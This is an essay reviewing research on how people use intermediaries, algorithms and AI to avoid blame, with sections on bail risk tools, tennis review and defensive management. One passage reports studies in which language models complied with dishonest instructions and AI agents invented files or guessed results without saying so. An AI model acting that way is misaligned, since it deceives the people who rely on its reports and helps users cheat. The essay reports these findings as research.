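The go-between does not even need much power. *Three Essays on Incentives in Small Groups* (Oexl, 2012) describes an experiment that Oexl ran with Zachary Grossman in California. One player, the "dictator", could give all four players $5 each or choose an unfair split that gave $9 each to the dictator and an intermediary, $2 to one recipient and nothing to the other. If the dictator delegated, the intermediary could decide only which recipient got the $2. A dictator who delegated had therefore already ruled out the fair split, much like a manager who sets up a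 system that can choose only among options the manager wants.

Recipients still punished dictators less for delegating. They took an average of $1.92 from a dictator who delegated and $2.58 from one who chose an unfair split directly. Delegation also led recipients to take more from the intermediary, $1.72 instead of $0.95. When the intermediary could only press a button that made a computer choose at random, recipients did not take significantly more from the intermediary.

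Yet only 15 of the 40 dictators in the main version delegated, while 13 chose an unfair split openly and 12 chose the fair one. In half of the sessions, Oexl also asked dictators how much punishment they expected. Those who expected delegation to reduce their punishment more were not significantly more likely to delegate. She suggests that getting someone else to do the harm might "feel wrong". With predictions from only half of the sessions, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who benefit from delegation chose it for that benefit.

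Using a go-between can also increase punishment. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announce how the decision-maker had divided some money. When there was room for shifting blame, recipients punished both of them more for an unfair decision if the spokesperson announced it. This does not contradict the Zurich result, because the spokesperson only delivered the message, but it suggests that people resent some attempts to keep a distance from an unpopular decision.

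### Telling a machine to cheat

The largest set of experiments on delegating to machines concerns dishonesty. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a task in which participants privately see the results of ten die rolls and report each one. For each roll, they earn as many US cents as the number they report, so they can earn more by lying.

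In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report for them. Those with a machine instructed it in one of three ways:

| How participants reported | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Report each roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | State which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Choose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
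| A goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to deniability. To cheat with explicit rules, a person has to write down a lie, such as telling the machine to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 2. Someone who turns the dial towards profit gets similar false reports without stating one, and can tell themselves they only asked the machine to do well.

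They can do this even if they know what the machine will do. Most people in a separate group who saw the training data correctly predicted how a machine trained on each set would behave.

Deniability is probably not the whole explanation. Honesty fell from 95% to 75% even when people gave the machine explicit written rules, which are no vaguer than a spoken lie. The researchers had not expected this drop. People may find it easier to lie through a machine, even when their instructions are precise. The dial may also have made dishonesty seem permitted, since it presented profit as a normal setting. Köbis and colleagues got similar results when they relabelled its ends "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", but the new labels still presented profit as a legitimate choice.

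No other participant could punish those who cheated, so any protection they got from delegating was mainly from their own guilt, and perhaps from the researchers' disapproval. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern in the answers. Relief from guilt is therefore a plausible explanation for the cheating, but the evidence is indirect.

In some other settings, acting through a machine makes people behave better. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews research in which people bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed than in person. Machines may therefore encourage selfishness only when people can instruct them without spelling out what they want.

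### People and machines as agents

The dial has no exact human equivalent, so Köbis and colleagues also asked 390 participants to write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Participants did not request significantly more cheating from the AI than from the human (p = 0.12).

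In a version about tax, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, knowing that 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. On average they wanted the AI to declare 82.9% of their income and the human agent to declare 85.0%. Köbis and colleagues point out that even a difference of two percentage points would matter to a tax authority, but it is far smaller than the effect of replacing explicit rules with a dial.

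These results suggest that people are tempted mainly by the chance to be vague, and only slightly, if at all, by the agent being a machine. A manager can be vague with staff too, by setting a sales target and asking not to hear how they reach it. But machines can take instructions in more ways than people can, and some of these make it easier to get an agent to cheat without telling it to.

Language models followed dishonest instructions far more often than people did. The researchers paid another 975 people to follow the instructions, and gave the same instructions to language models. People carried out 42% of the fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll task and 26% in the tax task, while OpenAI's GPT-4 carried out 93% and 61%, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.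 In a further die-roll test, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time. The best remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the user's instructions, but it would be hard to write such a ban for every task in which someone might cheat.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not hold for the models organisations use now. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The models typically guessed results, invented files or used other sources without saying so, and instructions meant to prevent this helped only a little. The test shows that AI agents may deceive the people they work for, but it does not show whether newer models still obey dishonest orders, because the users had not asked for help with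 cheating.

A more obedient agent makes delegation more attractive to someone with something to hide, because a human assistant may refuse or tell others. But Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence. A saved prompt asking an AI to cheat would ruin its author's excuse, though a record showing only that someone set a dial to profit would do less damage.

The researchers also let participants choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. This is a small example of people selecting AI by its behaviour. But dishonest agents earned participants more money, so their choices do not show that they wanted protection from blame.

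### Using protection without seeking it

In the second die-roll study by Köbis and colleagues, which had 801 participants, those with access to a machine could choose whether to use it. If people look for deniability, more of them should delegate when they can give vague instructions with a dial than when they have to write explicit rules. The researchers predicted this, but about half delegated whichever method they had. Those who delegated cheated about as much as the people in the first study, who had no choice about delegating. It seems that people took advantage of the dial's vagueness once they were using it, but that it did not lead more of them to delegate.

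After trying the task themselves and delegating it to both kinds of agent, 74% of participants in the two studies with written instructions said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

In Feier and colleagues' puzzle experiment, participants were more lenient towards someone who had delegated to a machine that failed, but there was again little sign that people delegated to get this leniency. Of the 73 people who could delegate to a machine, 41 did so (56.2%), compared with 35 of the 76 who could delegate to a person (46.1%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The best predictor of delegating was how many mistakes people thought they had made. People who disliked risk were also more likely to delegate. Most of those who delegated therefore seem to have been trying to get the puzzle right for the person whose bonus depended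 on it.

However, the experiment was too small to rule out a preference for machines. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere between 6 percentage points less delegation to machines than to people and 26 points more. Participants also chose only once, so they could not learn that machines offered better protection, whereas the players in Zurich seem to have learned that delegating to people protected them.

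The stakes may matter too, since people may well seek protection from blame when the threat is obvious and large, as it often is at work, and ignore it when a few cents are at stake. After a failure, delegating to the machine was worth about 44 cents more than doing the puzzles oneself, but participants could not have known this in advance. In the die-roll task, participants could earn at most 60 cents from ten reports. By contrast, a player in Zurich who chose the unfair split knew they could lose seven of their nine points.

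A direct test would repeat the Zurich comparison with an AI in place of player B, to see whether people delegate more when someone can punish them. Neither Feier and colleagues nor Köbis and colleagues ran this test. Other participants could always punish the delegator in the puzzle experiment and never could in the die-roll studies.

People who delegate to an AI to protect themselves from guilt might partly defeat their purpose by choosing to do so. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw an AI felt less responsible if they had no choice about what to do. Those who had a meaningful choice felt that they shared responsibility with the AI and its developer. An employee whose company requires them to use an AI may therefore feel less guilty about its mistakes than one who chose to use it.

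Whether people seek protection from blame, or only use it when AI happens to provide it, matters for the wider argument. If they only use it, AI could still change how they behave, for example by making them more willing to cheat. But the protection would not lead them to choose AI over a colleague, or one AI over another. The pressure to choose protective systems would then have to come from employers or whoever buys the software.

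### Distrust of algorithms

Many people avoid algorithms even when using them would be sensible, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. The opposite tendency, giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm, is called algorithm appreciation. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) trace the evidence for each to a well-known study. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people may reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than another person.

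Researchers have since tried to work out when each tendency appears. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues cite evidence in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) that people rely on algorithms less for tasks they see as subjective. Experts are often more averse to algorithms than other people, according to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025). *Who's Sense is This?* (2026) suggests that people avoid algorithms when a bad decision would have serious consequences, as in university admissions, and welcome them when little is at stake, as in predicting which songs will be popular. This is only a guess, because it comes from comparing two studies that also differed in other ways. If it is right, people are least willing to use algorithms for the decisions that expose them to the most blame.

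In a laboratory study published in 2018, Gogoll and Uhl, who later worked with Feier on the puzzle experiment, found that people were strongly averse to delegating a task to a machine when the result affected someone else's money. Feier and colleagues report that neither distrust of the machine nor doubts about its usefulness explained this. People may have feared looking careless if they left another person's earnings to a machine. If so, the wish to avoid blame would discourage them from delegating to AI.

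The puzzle experiment also involved another person's money, but participants delegated to machines at least as often as to people. They had seen a chart showing that the machine made as many mistakes as the humans in the room, which may have reassured them. But Gogoll and Uhl had found that trust did not explain the aversion, so the two results remain hard to reconcile.

### What other people think of using AI

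A decision-maker's own opinion of AI matters less for blame than the opinion of whoever will judge them. If a hospital's board trusts its diagnostic software more than its doctors, a doctor risks blame by ignoring the software but not by following it. If the board distrusts the software, relying on it may damage the doctor's reputation before anything goes wrong.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked participants how socially appropriate it was to divide money in different ways. Participants considered unfair offers even less appropriate when they came from a machine acting for a person than when they came from a human. Someone who uses an AI to make a harsh offer may therefore attract more disapproval than someone who makes it themselves.

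Nyilasy and colleagues found that people assign extra responsibility to an employee with an AI teammate, so a human colleague may also protect an employee from blame better than an AI would. Employees who expected this would have a reason to share risky work with a person instead.

The difference for advice is much smaller, and it applies to credit as well as blame. In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, people who followed an AI's advice got slightly more of the responsibility for both selfish and generous decisions than people who followed a person's advice. Someone who mainly wants credit therefore has a reason to take advice from an AI, and someone who mainly fears blame has a reason to take it from a person, but differences this small are unlikely to affect their choice.

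Aversion to algorithms could also remove the protection from blame when people need it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists low tolerance for an algorithm's mistakes as one cause of this aversion. A manager can point to the system's good record before a failure, but afterwards the people judging the manager have just seen it go wrong and may ask why anyone trusted it. The excuse would be even weaker for another manager who kept using the system after its first public failure.

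Surveys suggest that many people want to keep the authority that exposes them to blame. Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults about AI agents in 45 situations, from booking travel to managing money. Participants were often happy for an AI to do much of the work if a person kept some oversight or the final say. Wheeler and colleagues also describe an earlier survey by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 occupations, in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts thought necessary.

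Someone who mainly wanted to avoid blame would usually want less authority, since people blame a judge who follows an algorithm partly because the judge makes the final decision. But neither survey asked directly about blame, and many of the tasks Wheeler and colleagues chose were private, with no boss to answer to. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that most research on delegating to AI measures what people intend or report, not what they do when a decision has serious consequences. An employee may say in a survey that they want to make the final decision, but still follow the AI when a mistake could get them fired.

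## How a recommendation changes what a mistake costs the decision-maker

Some of the most useful evidence from real workplaces comes from American bail hearings. After an arrest, a judge decides within minutes whether the defendant can go home to await trial or must first post money bail. Defendants who cannot pay stay in jail. Many courts give the judge an algorithm's estimate of the risk of pretrial misconduct (missing a court date or getting arrested again). The judge still decides, but the algorithm's advice can change how much the judge stands to lose if the decision turns out badly.

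### Predictions and recommendations

A prediction estimates what will happen, for example by giving a defendant a risk score. A recommendation is advice to the judge on what to do, such as release or detain. Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn scores into recommendations, and the same scores are compatible with very different cut-offs.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), the economist Alex Albright gives an example from Kentucky. The state scored defendants from 0 to 24, and from June 2011 it recommended release without money bail for anyone who scored below 14. That covered about 90% of cases, although judges had previously granted such release in only 32%. A cut-off of 4 would have roughly matched what judges were already doing, and a cut-off of 2 would have pushed them to be harsher.

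Albright tests two theories of how recommendations affect judges. One is that they only inform judges about the risk. The other is that they reduce the personal consequences of a mistake, because a judge who followed a recommendation can share the blame with whoever made it.

In her model, judges worry only about their reputations, which the two possible mistakes affect very differently. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can find out how a harmless person kept in jail would have behaved. In *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, McKay (2025) points out that lenders face the same imbalance, since no one learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

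### A simple model of the judge's choice

A simplified version of this reasoning shows how a recommendation could change a decision without telling the judge anything new. Suppose the judge thinks a defendant has a probability *p* of misconduct if released. Detaining the defendant costs the judge *d*, and a release that goes wrong brings blame of *c*. If the algorithm recommended release, the judge escapes a share *s* of that blame. Releasing the defendant then has an expected cost of *pc*(1 − *s*), so the judge does it if

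*p* < *d* / (*c*(1 − *s*)).

The numbers below are purely illustrative, with *d* = 2 and *c* = 10.

| Recommendation | Blame for a bad release | Judge releases if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20% |
| Release, which removes 40% of the blame | 6 | 33% |
| Detain, which adds 50% to the blame for releasing | 15 | 13% |

Protection from blame matters most in borderline cases. A judge would keep a defendant with a 25% risk in jail without a recommendation but release them if the algorithm recommended it, even though the judge's estimate of the risk is the same. A defendant with a 5% or 60% risk would get the same decision either way.

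The value of *s* is not necessarily positive, since Ozer and colleagues found no reduction in blame for a judge who followed an algorithm. If judges expected 10% more blame for following a recommendation to release, their threshold would fall from 20% to 18%. But judges act on the blame they expect, and they may expect more protection than the public would give them.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, start from the opposite assumption. In their model, following a recommendation earns no discount, but a mistake made against it hurts more. Let *a* be the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved and *b* the cost of releasing someone who commits misconduct. The judge suffers an extra loss *x* for wrongly detaining someone whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and *y* for wrongly releasing someone whom it recommended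 detaining. The thresholds are then:

- *a* / (*a* + *b*) without a recommendation
- (*a* + *x*) / (*a* + *b* + *x*) if the algorithm recommends release
- *a* / (*a* + *b* + *y*) if it recommends detention

With *a* = 2, *b* = 8, *x* = 2 and *y* = 5, these come to 20%, 33% and 13%, as in the table. A judge who expects protection from blame for following a recommendation can therefore make the same decisions as one who expects trouble for going against it, and court records alone would not show which motive a judge had.

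McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that judges may fear audits or a public backlash, but also that people may treat the recommended option as a reference point and feel a loss more keenly when they have departed from it. The second effect could occur even if nobody else was watching, so the extra loss need not be blame.

Whatever the cause, judges in this model follow recommendations too closely and make too little use of what only they know, such as how a defendant answered questions in court. McLaughlin and Spiess propose recommending an option less often if judges are afraid to reject it. They also suggest that an algorithm should sometimes withhold its advice in borderline cases, where its information helps least and the judge's helps most.

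### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky's risk assessment was a 12-question checklist. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a previous misdemeanour conviction added two. Over the phone, a court officer could tell the judge the risk level (low, moderate or high) but not the score.

On 8 June 2011 a new state law began recommending release without money bail for people at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so if recommendations only inform judges, the new ones should have had no effect. If they reduce the consequences judges face for a mistake, judges should have become more lenient towards people at low and moderate risk.

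Albright examined about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. She left out offences for which the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because that change would have altered the mix of defendants.

One of her two research designs, differences-in-differences, compares the change in decisions for defendants who received the new recommendation with the change for high-risk defendants, who did not. The rate of release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points more in the group with the recommendation, an increase of about half from a starting point of 31%.

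The other design compares defendants who scored just below the cut-off with those who scored just above it. After the law took effect, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to release those just below. Part of that gap was unrelated to the recommendation, because defendants above the cut-off also carried a "high risk" label and more of them had felony convictions. Those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation, compared with a release rate of 16% for defendants who scored 14.

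The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some of them may have been responding to new information rather than to the recommendation. To estimate how often this happened, Albright compared cases on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same and only the label changes. The label made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 afterwards, which suggests that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% reduces the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Her main finding, that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, comes from this estimate.

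The exact range is less certain than it looks because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law and calculated the range from her central estimates without allowing for their margins of error. But she found a similar pattern among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges would have learned little from a "low risk" label on these defendants, yet releases without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Together, these results are good evidence that the recommendation itself changed decisions.

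### Explaining the Kentucky result

Albright describes her results as "consistent with" recommendations reducing judges' liability, by which she means damage to their reputations, not legal liability. She did not measure how much blame judges expected or received, so the explanation rests on ruling out the idea that recommendations only convey the risk level.

Judges may have followed the recommendation for other reasons. They may have felt a duty to do what the legislature asked, whether or not doing so protected them. Following it may also have been the easiest option, since overriding it meant giving a reason. Or the recommendation may have given them new information after all. The labels ranked defendants without giving the probability of misconduct, so a judge might reasonably have concluded from the law that "moderate" risk was lower than it sounded.

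The evidence that judges wanted protection from blame is anecdotal. Albright cites a report that New York judges often told their courts they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. She also cites a school therapist who was reluctant to contradict an algorithm: "You have this thing telling you someone is high risk". In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail went on to kill, and a district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. These examples suggest that people expect to be protected if they follow a recommendation and to get into trouble if they ignore one, but they do not show how common this expectation is among judges.

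The effect does not seem to depend on AI. Kentucky's tool was a checklist, and Albright cites earlier research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, an older way of influencing judges. When the guideline sentence was miscalculated, the error still affected the sentence the judge imposed. McKay reports that Albright thinks some of the blame for a lenient decision in Kentucky may have passed to the legislature. A software company's recommendation might protect decision-makers less, because it lacks the authority of law.

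### How judges explain their use of scores

Asking judges about their motives is more direct, although they may not answer candidly. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the sociologist Sino Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts. The judges cited risk scores when doing so was useful and otherwise ignored them.

A judge whom Esthappan calls Hall admitted to sometimes using the score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want". If a victim wanted the defendant locked up, Hall could explain that the law and the score guided the decision. Other judges said they feared news coverage. Judges in one county spoke of a local newspaper "rule", which meant avoiding any decision today that might put them in the paper tomorrow.

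But a score did not bind judges. Esthappan watched a judge called Garcia detain a man with a low score because he was accused of a violent crime involving a high-capacity gun magazine. Garcia also described rejecting a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, because the score reflected a long criminal record. When judges departed from a score, they often began with the word "despite" and then gave their own assessment of the case.

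Esthappan concludes that judges could face political trouble for releasing someone with a high score, but not for being harsh to someone with a low one. If so, a recommendation to detain puts more pressure on a judge than a recommendation to release. He argues that judges used the scores to legitimise punitive decisions. In Hall's example, however, the score helped to justify a release that the victim opposed. The interviews show that a score can protect judges from blame whether they detain or release someone, but not how often judges changed a decision because of that protection.

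Judges also used scores for reasons that had little to do with blame. Hearings typically lasted about five minutes, and some judges received the paperwork as the case began. One judge, called Brown, found the score most useful when there was no time to read the file.

Hartmann and Wenzelburger's smaller study, *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions* (2021), found that saving officials from guesswork mattered much more than shifting blame. They expected both motives to appear in Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, where courts had adopted a risk assessment tool called COMPAS. The six people they interviewed, who included judges, lawyers and officials, welcomed the tool as evidence for decisions that had previously been closer to guesses. None mentioned avoiding blame as a reason for following it.

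This is a good reason not to assume that officials want a scapegoat whenever they use an algorithm, but it is weak evidence that they don't want one. Hartmann and Wenzelburger thought the subject was too sensitive to ask about directly, and they acknowledge that people may have chosen not to mention it. The county had also joined a national programme to promote such tools, and most of the experts there had helped decide how to introduce them, so the interviewees had reason to speak well of the results.

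The two motives are also hard to separate. One interviewee said that using all the available information let a person decide "with a clear conscience", even if the decision turned out to be wrong. This describes both relief from uncertainty and protection from guilt. Another said that judges now asked whether anyone had carried out a COMPAS assessment, and that a lawyer who answered no had "better have a reason". Using the tool had become part of doing the job properly, so people who used it had less to explain.

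The Wisconsin and Kentucky findings can both be right. COMPAS gave officials information they had not had before, and they valued it. In Kentucky most judges already had the information, so Albright could look for any effect a recommendation had beyond that of the information.

### Elections and shocking cases

If judges follow algorithms partly for protection, they should follow them more closely when they have more to lose. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the election, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

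The timing suggests that judges were responding to public scrutiny and not to new information about the defendants. It is less clear that they wanted the algorithm to protect them from blame. In the simple model, an election that raises the blame for a bad release from 10 to 15 lowers the threshold for detention from 20% to 13%, even without an algorithm. A judge who became harsher before an election would detain more high-risk defendants, and so would appear to follow the algorithm more closely. A sharper test would be whether judges also follow release recommendations more often before an election, which they might do if they wanted protection from blame but not if they wanted to look tough.

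Judges also seem to react to frightening events in other cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined how well judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did when they overrode an algorithm. The less skilled judges detained many more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. They could learn almost nothing about the next defendant from that case, and their predictions did not detectably improve.

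Angelova and colleagues interpret this as overreaction to a vivid event. Albright suggests it could also be a response to blame, if such arrests make the public more critical of lenient judges. The more skilled judges reacted much less. A difference in judgment explains this more easily than blame does, since all the judges presumably faced much the same public, but the more skilled judges may also have worried less about criticism.

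### Tennis officials under review

Bail algorithms advise judges before they decide. A machine can also check a decision afterwards, which exposes the person's mistakes instead of protecting the person from blame. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened when professional tennis introduced this kind of review in 2006. Officials still called each ball in or out without help, but players could challenge a call. A camera system called Hawk-Eye then showed on a large screen where the ball had landed, and overturned the call if it was wrong.

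Hawk-Eye was recording balls at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could measure mistakes under both systems. They compared 109 men's singles matches without review and 589 with it. Once review began, officials became more inclined to call close balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the share they wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres inside the line, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points.

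This is probably because the two mistakes had different consequences. If Hawk-Eye showed that a ball called in was really out, the review usually settled who had won the point. If a ball called out was really in, the mistaken call had already stopped play, and the chair umpire had to decide whether to award the point or replay it, a decision players could also dispute. Officials therefore seem to have moved towards the mistake that caused them less trouble.

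The officials' behaviour within matches fits this explanation. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, they called more close balls "in", and after it overturned an "in" call, they called fewer "in". The first reaction was stronger. A senior official told the researchers that nobody had instructed officials to make more "in" calls.

But officials may also have been learning from their mistakes or avoiding embarrassment, and the study cannot separate these motives from a fear of disputes. The shift after 2006 is also less certain than its size suggests. When the researchers looked only at tournaments they had observed under both systems, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.152).

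Officials showed no sign of becoming careless because a machine could correct them. Among balls within 100 millimetres of the line, the overall rate of mistakes fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could be due to chance. An employer that looked only at total mistakes would therefore have missed the main change. Almog and colleagues calculate that if an uncorrected mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as bad as an uncorrected mistaken "out" call, officials' reactions make the system less valuable than its ability to correct mistakes would suggest.

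Worry about what others will think of them can also discourage workers from using a machine. Almog and colleagues describe experiments by Almog in which people who cared about their image disregarded AI recommendations, and workers used AI less when an evaluator could see that they relied on it.

### When protection from blame helps

Protection from blame can improve decisions if officials were too cautious to begin with. A judge hears much less about the harms of unnecessary detention, which fall mostly on the defendant, than about a release that ends in violence. McKay describes a Kentucky man who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not pay bail of $7,500. People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and detained people are more likely to plead guilty.

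In the simple model, suppose that the harm of detaining someone is a third of the harm of pretrial misconduct. Society would then want judges to release anyone with a risk below 33%. If detaining someone feels only a fifth as bad to a judge as a bad release, the judge will release only people with a risk below 20%, and so detain too many. A recommendation that removes 40% of the blame for a bad release brings the threshold back to 33%, even if the judge becomes no braver or more compassionate.

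Something like this may have happened in Eau Claire. Hartmann and Wenzelburger report that prosecutors became more willing to accept alternatives to a felony conviction for some first-time drug offenders if COMPAS rated them low risk. One interviewee said it had been hard to get prosecutors to agree before, because they did not know who the serious dealers were. Better information may explain the whole change, but a prosecutor who agreed to leniency could also cite the score if the decision went wrong.

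Kleinberg and colleagues, whose work Albright cites, estimated that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could reduce the jail population by 42% without increasing crime. Discouraging judges from overriding an algorithm could help too. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with letting the algorithm choose the same number of people to release. The other 10% of judges did better, so pressuring them to follow the algorithm would waste their skill.

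However, a recommendation protects people who follow it even when it is wrong, and whoever sets the cut-off decides which mistakes to excuse. The same protection that encouraged release in Kentucky could encourage detention if the state moved the cut-off from 14 to 2. Albright's study shows that judges released more people without money bail, but not whether the additional releases were good decisions. Kentucky's voters could at least blame the legislators who chose the cut-off. If a private developer chose it instead, judges might get similar protection, but voters could not remove the developer from office.

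## Whether organisations adopt AI for protection from blame

A bail judge who follows a tool's recommendation decides one case at a time, and someone else usually chose the tool. The buyer's choice affects thousands of decisions about people the buyer may never meet. Blame avoidance matters in that choice if buyers would give up something else, such as accuracy, for protection. It is fairly easy to describe when they would make that trade, but much harder to show that any organisation has made it.

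### When a manager would buy the worse system

Suppose a manager has to choose between two systems. The plain one makes errors in a share *e*₀ of cases and the protective one in a share *e*₁. The protective system removes a share *s* of the blame for each error, as a recommendation did for the judge. A manager who cares only about blame prefers the protective system whenever

*e*₁(1 − *s*) < *e*₀.

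As a hypothetical example, if the plain system has an error rate of 5% and the protective one removes 40% of the blame, the manager will accept an error rate of up to 5%/0.6, or about 8.3%. In 1,000 decisions, that means 83 errors instead of 50. The manager is blamed no more than before, because 60% of the blame for 83 errors is about the same as all of the blame for 50.

An owner who bears the full loss from every error would reject the protective system if it made even slightly more errors than the plain one. The problem therefore arises only when whoever chooses the system does not bear the full loss from its errors. This is true of a hired manager, but not of a shopkeeper who buys software for her own shop. Paying managers by results makes them bear more of that loss. If half of the manager's loss from an error is lost pay, which the system cannot protect, the highest error rate the manager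 will accept falls from 8.3% to 6.25%.

The interests of a whole organisation can also differ from the public's. When an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for treatment, the patient bears most of the loss and the insurer keeps the money, so its owners might accept an inaccurate system even if it protected nobody from blame. The fact that an organisation bought an inaccurate system therefore does not show why it did so.

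As with the judge, *s* could also be negative. If using AI increased the manager's blame by 10%, the manager would give up the plain system only for one with an error rate below about 4.5%.

### How often managers protect themselves

Managers seem to sacrifice their organisation's interests to protect themselves. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They called a decision "defensive" if the manager chose an option that was second best for the organisation because it protected the manager from possible negative consequences. On average, managers said 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. About 80% reported at least one such decision, and 17% said at least half were defensive.

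Artinger and colleagues consider these figures conservative, because people tend to under-report defensive decisions and some bosses may not have passed on the invitation for fear of the results. But the question opened with a statement that such decisions are frequent, which may have encouraged managers to report more. Perhaps 1,500 to 2,700 of the administration's roughly 20,000 managers received the invitation, so those who answered may not have been typical.

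"Defensive" also covers more than avoiding blame. Of the examples managers gave, 35% were about avoiding conflict. One manager, for instance, kept a senior colleague whom they expected to harm the team. Another 19% were about giving in to pressure from superiors. In one example that did involve a supplier, a department kept using a bad outside IT service instead of looking for a better one. The researchers attributed this to a lack of motivation, not fear.

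Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their teams responded to failure by looking for its causes instead of someone to blame (a correlation of −0.31). Managers under the direct influence of local politicians did not report significantly more defensive decisions than other managers, so the pressure to make them doesn't come only from elections.

A later experiment gives better evidence about causes. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave workplace scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. Managers made more defensive decisions when the scenario combined inauthentic leadership with a team in which people did not feel safe taking risks or admitting mistakes. The researchers put the value of opportunities lost to defensive decisions at 10.8% of the organisation's annual revenue, which they describe as a first estimate.

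Neither study asked about AI. They support the assumption that many managers will accept a worse result for the organisation to protect themselves, but buying AI software would not much help a manager who dreads an argument with a colleague.

### Consultants and competitors

Managers could buy protection from blame before AI. Artinger and colleagues write that managers hire consulting firms after making up their minds, so that the firm can serve as a scapegoat if the decision fails. They treat this as common knowledge and give no figures for how often it happens.

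If consulting firms already protect organisations from blame, AI has to compete with them. A consulting firm has a well-known name, signs its report and can answer questions from an angry board. Software can't do that, but it costs much less per decision. No insurer would hire consultants to justify each of 100,000 refusals, but a model can produce a score and a written reason for every one. AI may therefore do more to extend this protection to routine decisions than to replace consultants in large ones.

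Organisations can also protect themselves by doing what everyone else does. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations facing uncertainty copy others that seem more legitimate or successful. This copying makes organisations in the same field more alike, even if it does not make them more efficient.

In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein gave a related explanation based on managers' careers. In their model, able managers tend to receive similar information about an investment, while poor managers receive only noise. If several managers make the same investment and it fails, observers may conclude that they were able but unlucky, since the same misleading information could have reached all of them. A manager who fails alone looks incompetent. Managers who care about their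 reputations may therefore copy an earlier investment even when their own information suggests it is a mistake.

A hospital director who buys the diagnostic system that neighbouring hospitals use would get this protection regardless of how the system works, and would get the same protection from buying a popular scanner. Imitation therefore favours the market leader, which may not be the product with the best paper trail. Imitation can also be sensible, because other hospitals' purchases are some evidence that the system works. To tell whether a director was avoiding blame or following that evidence, an observer would need to know what the director privately thought of the system before buying it.

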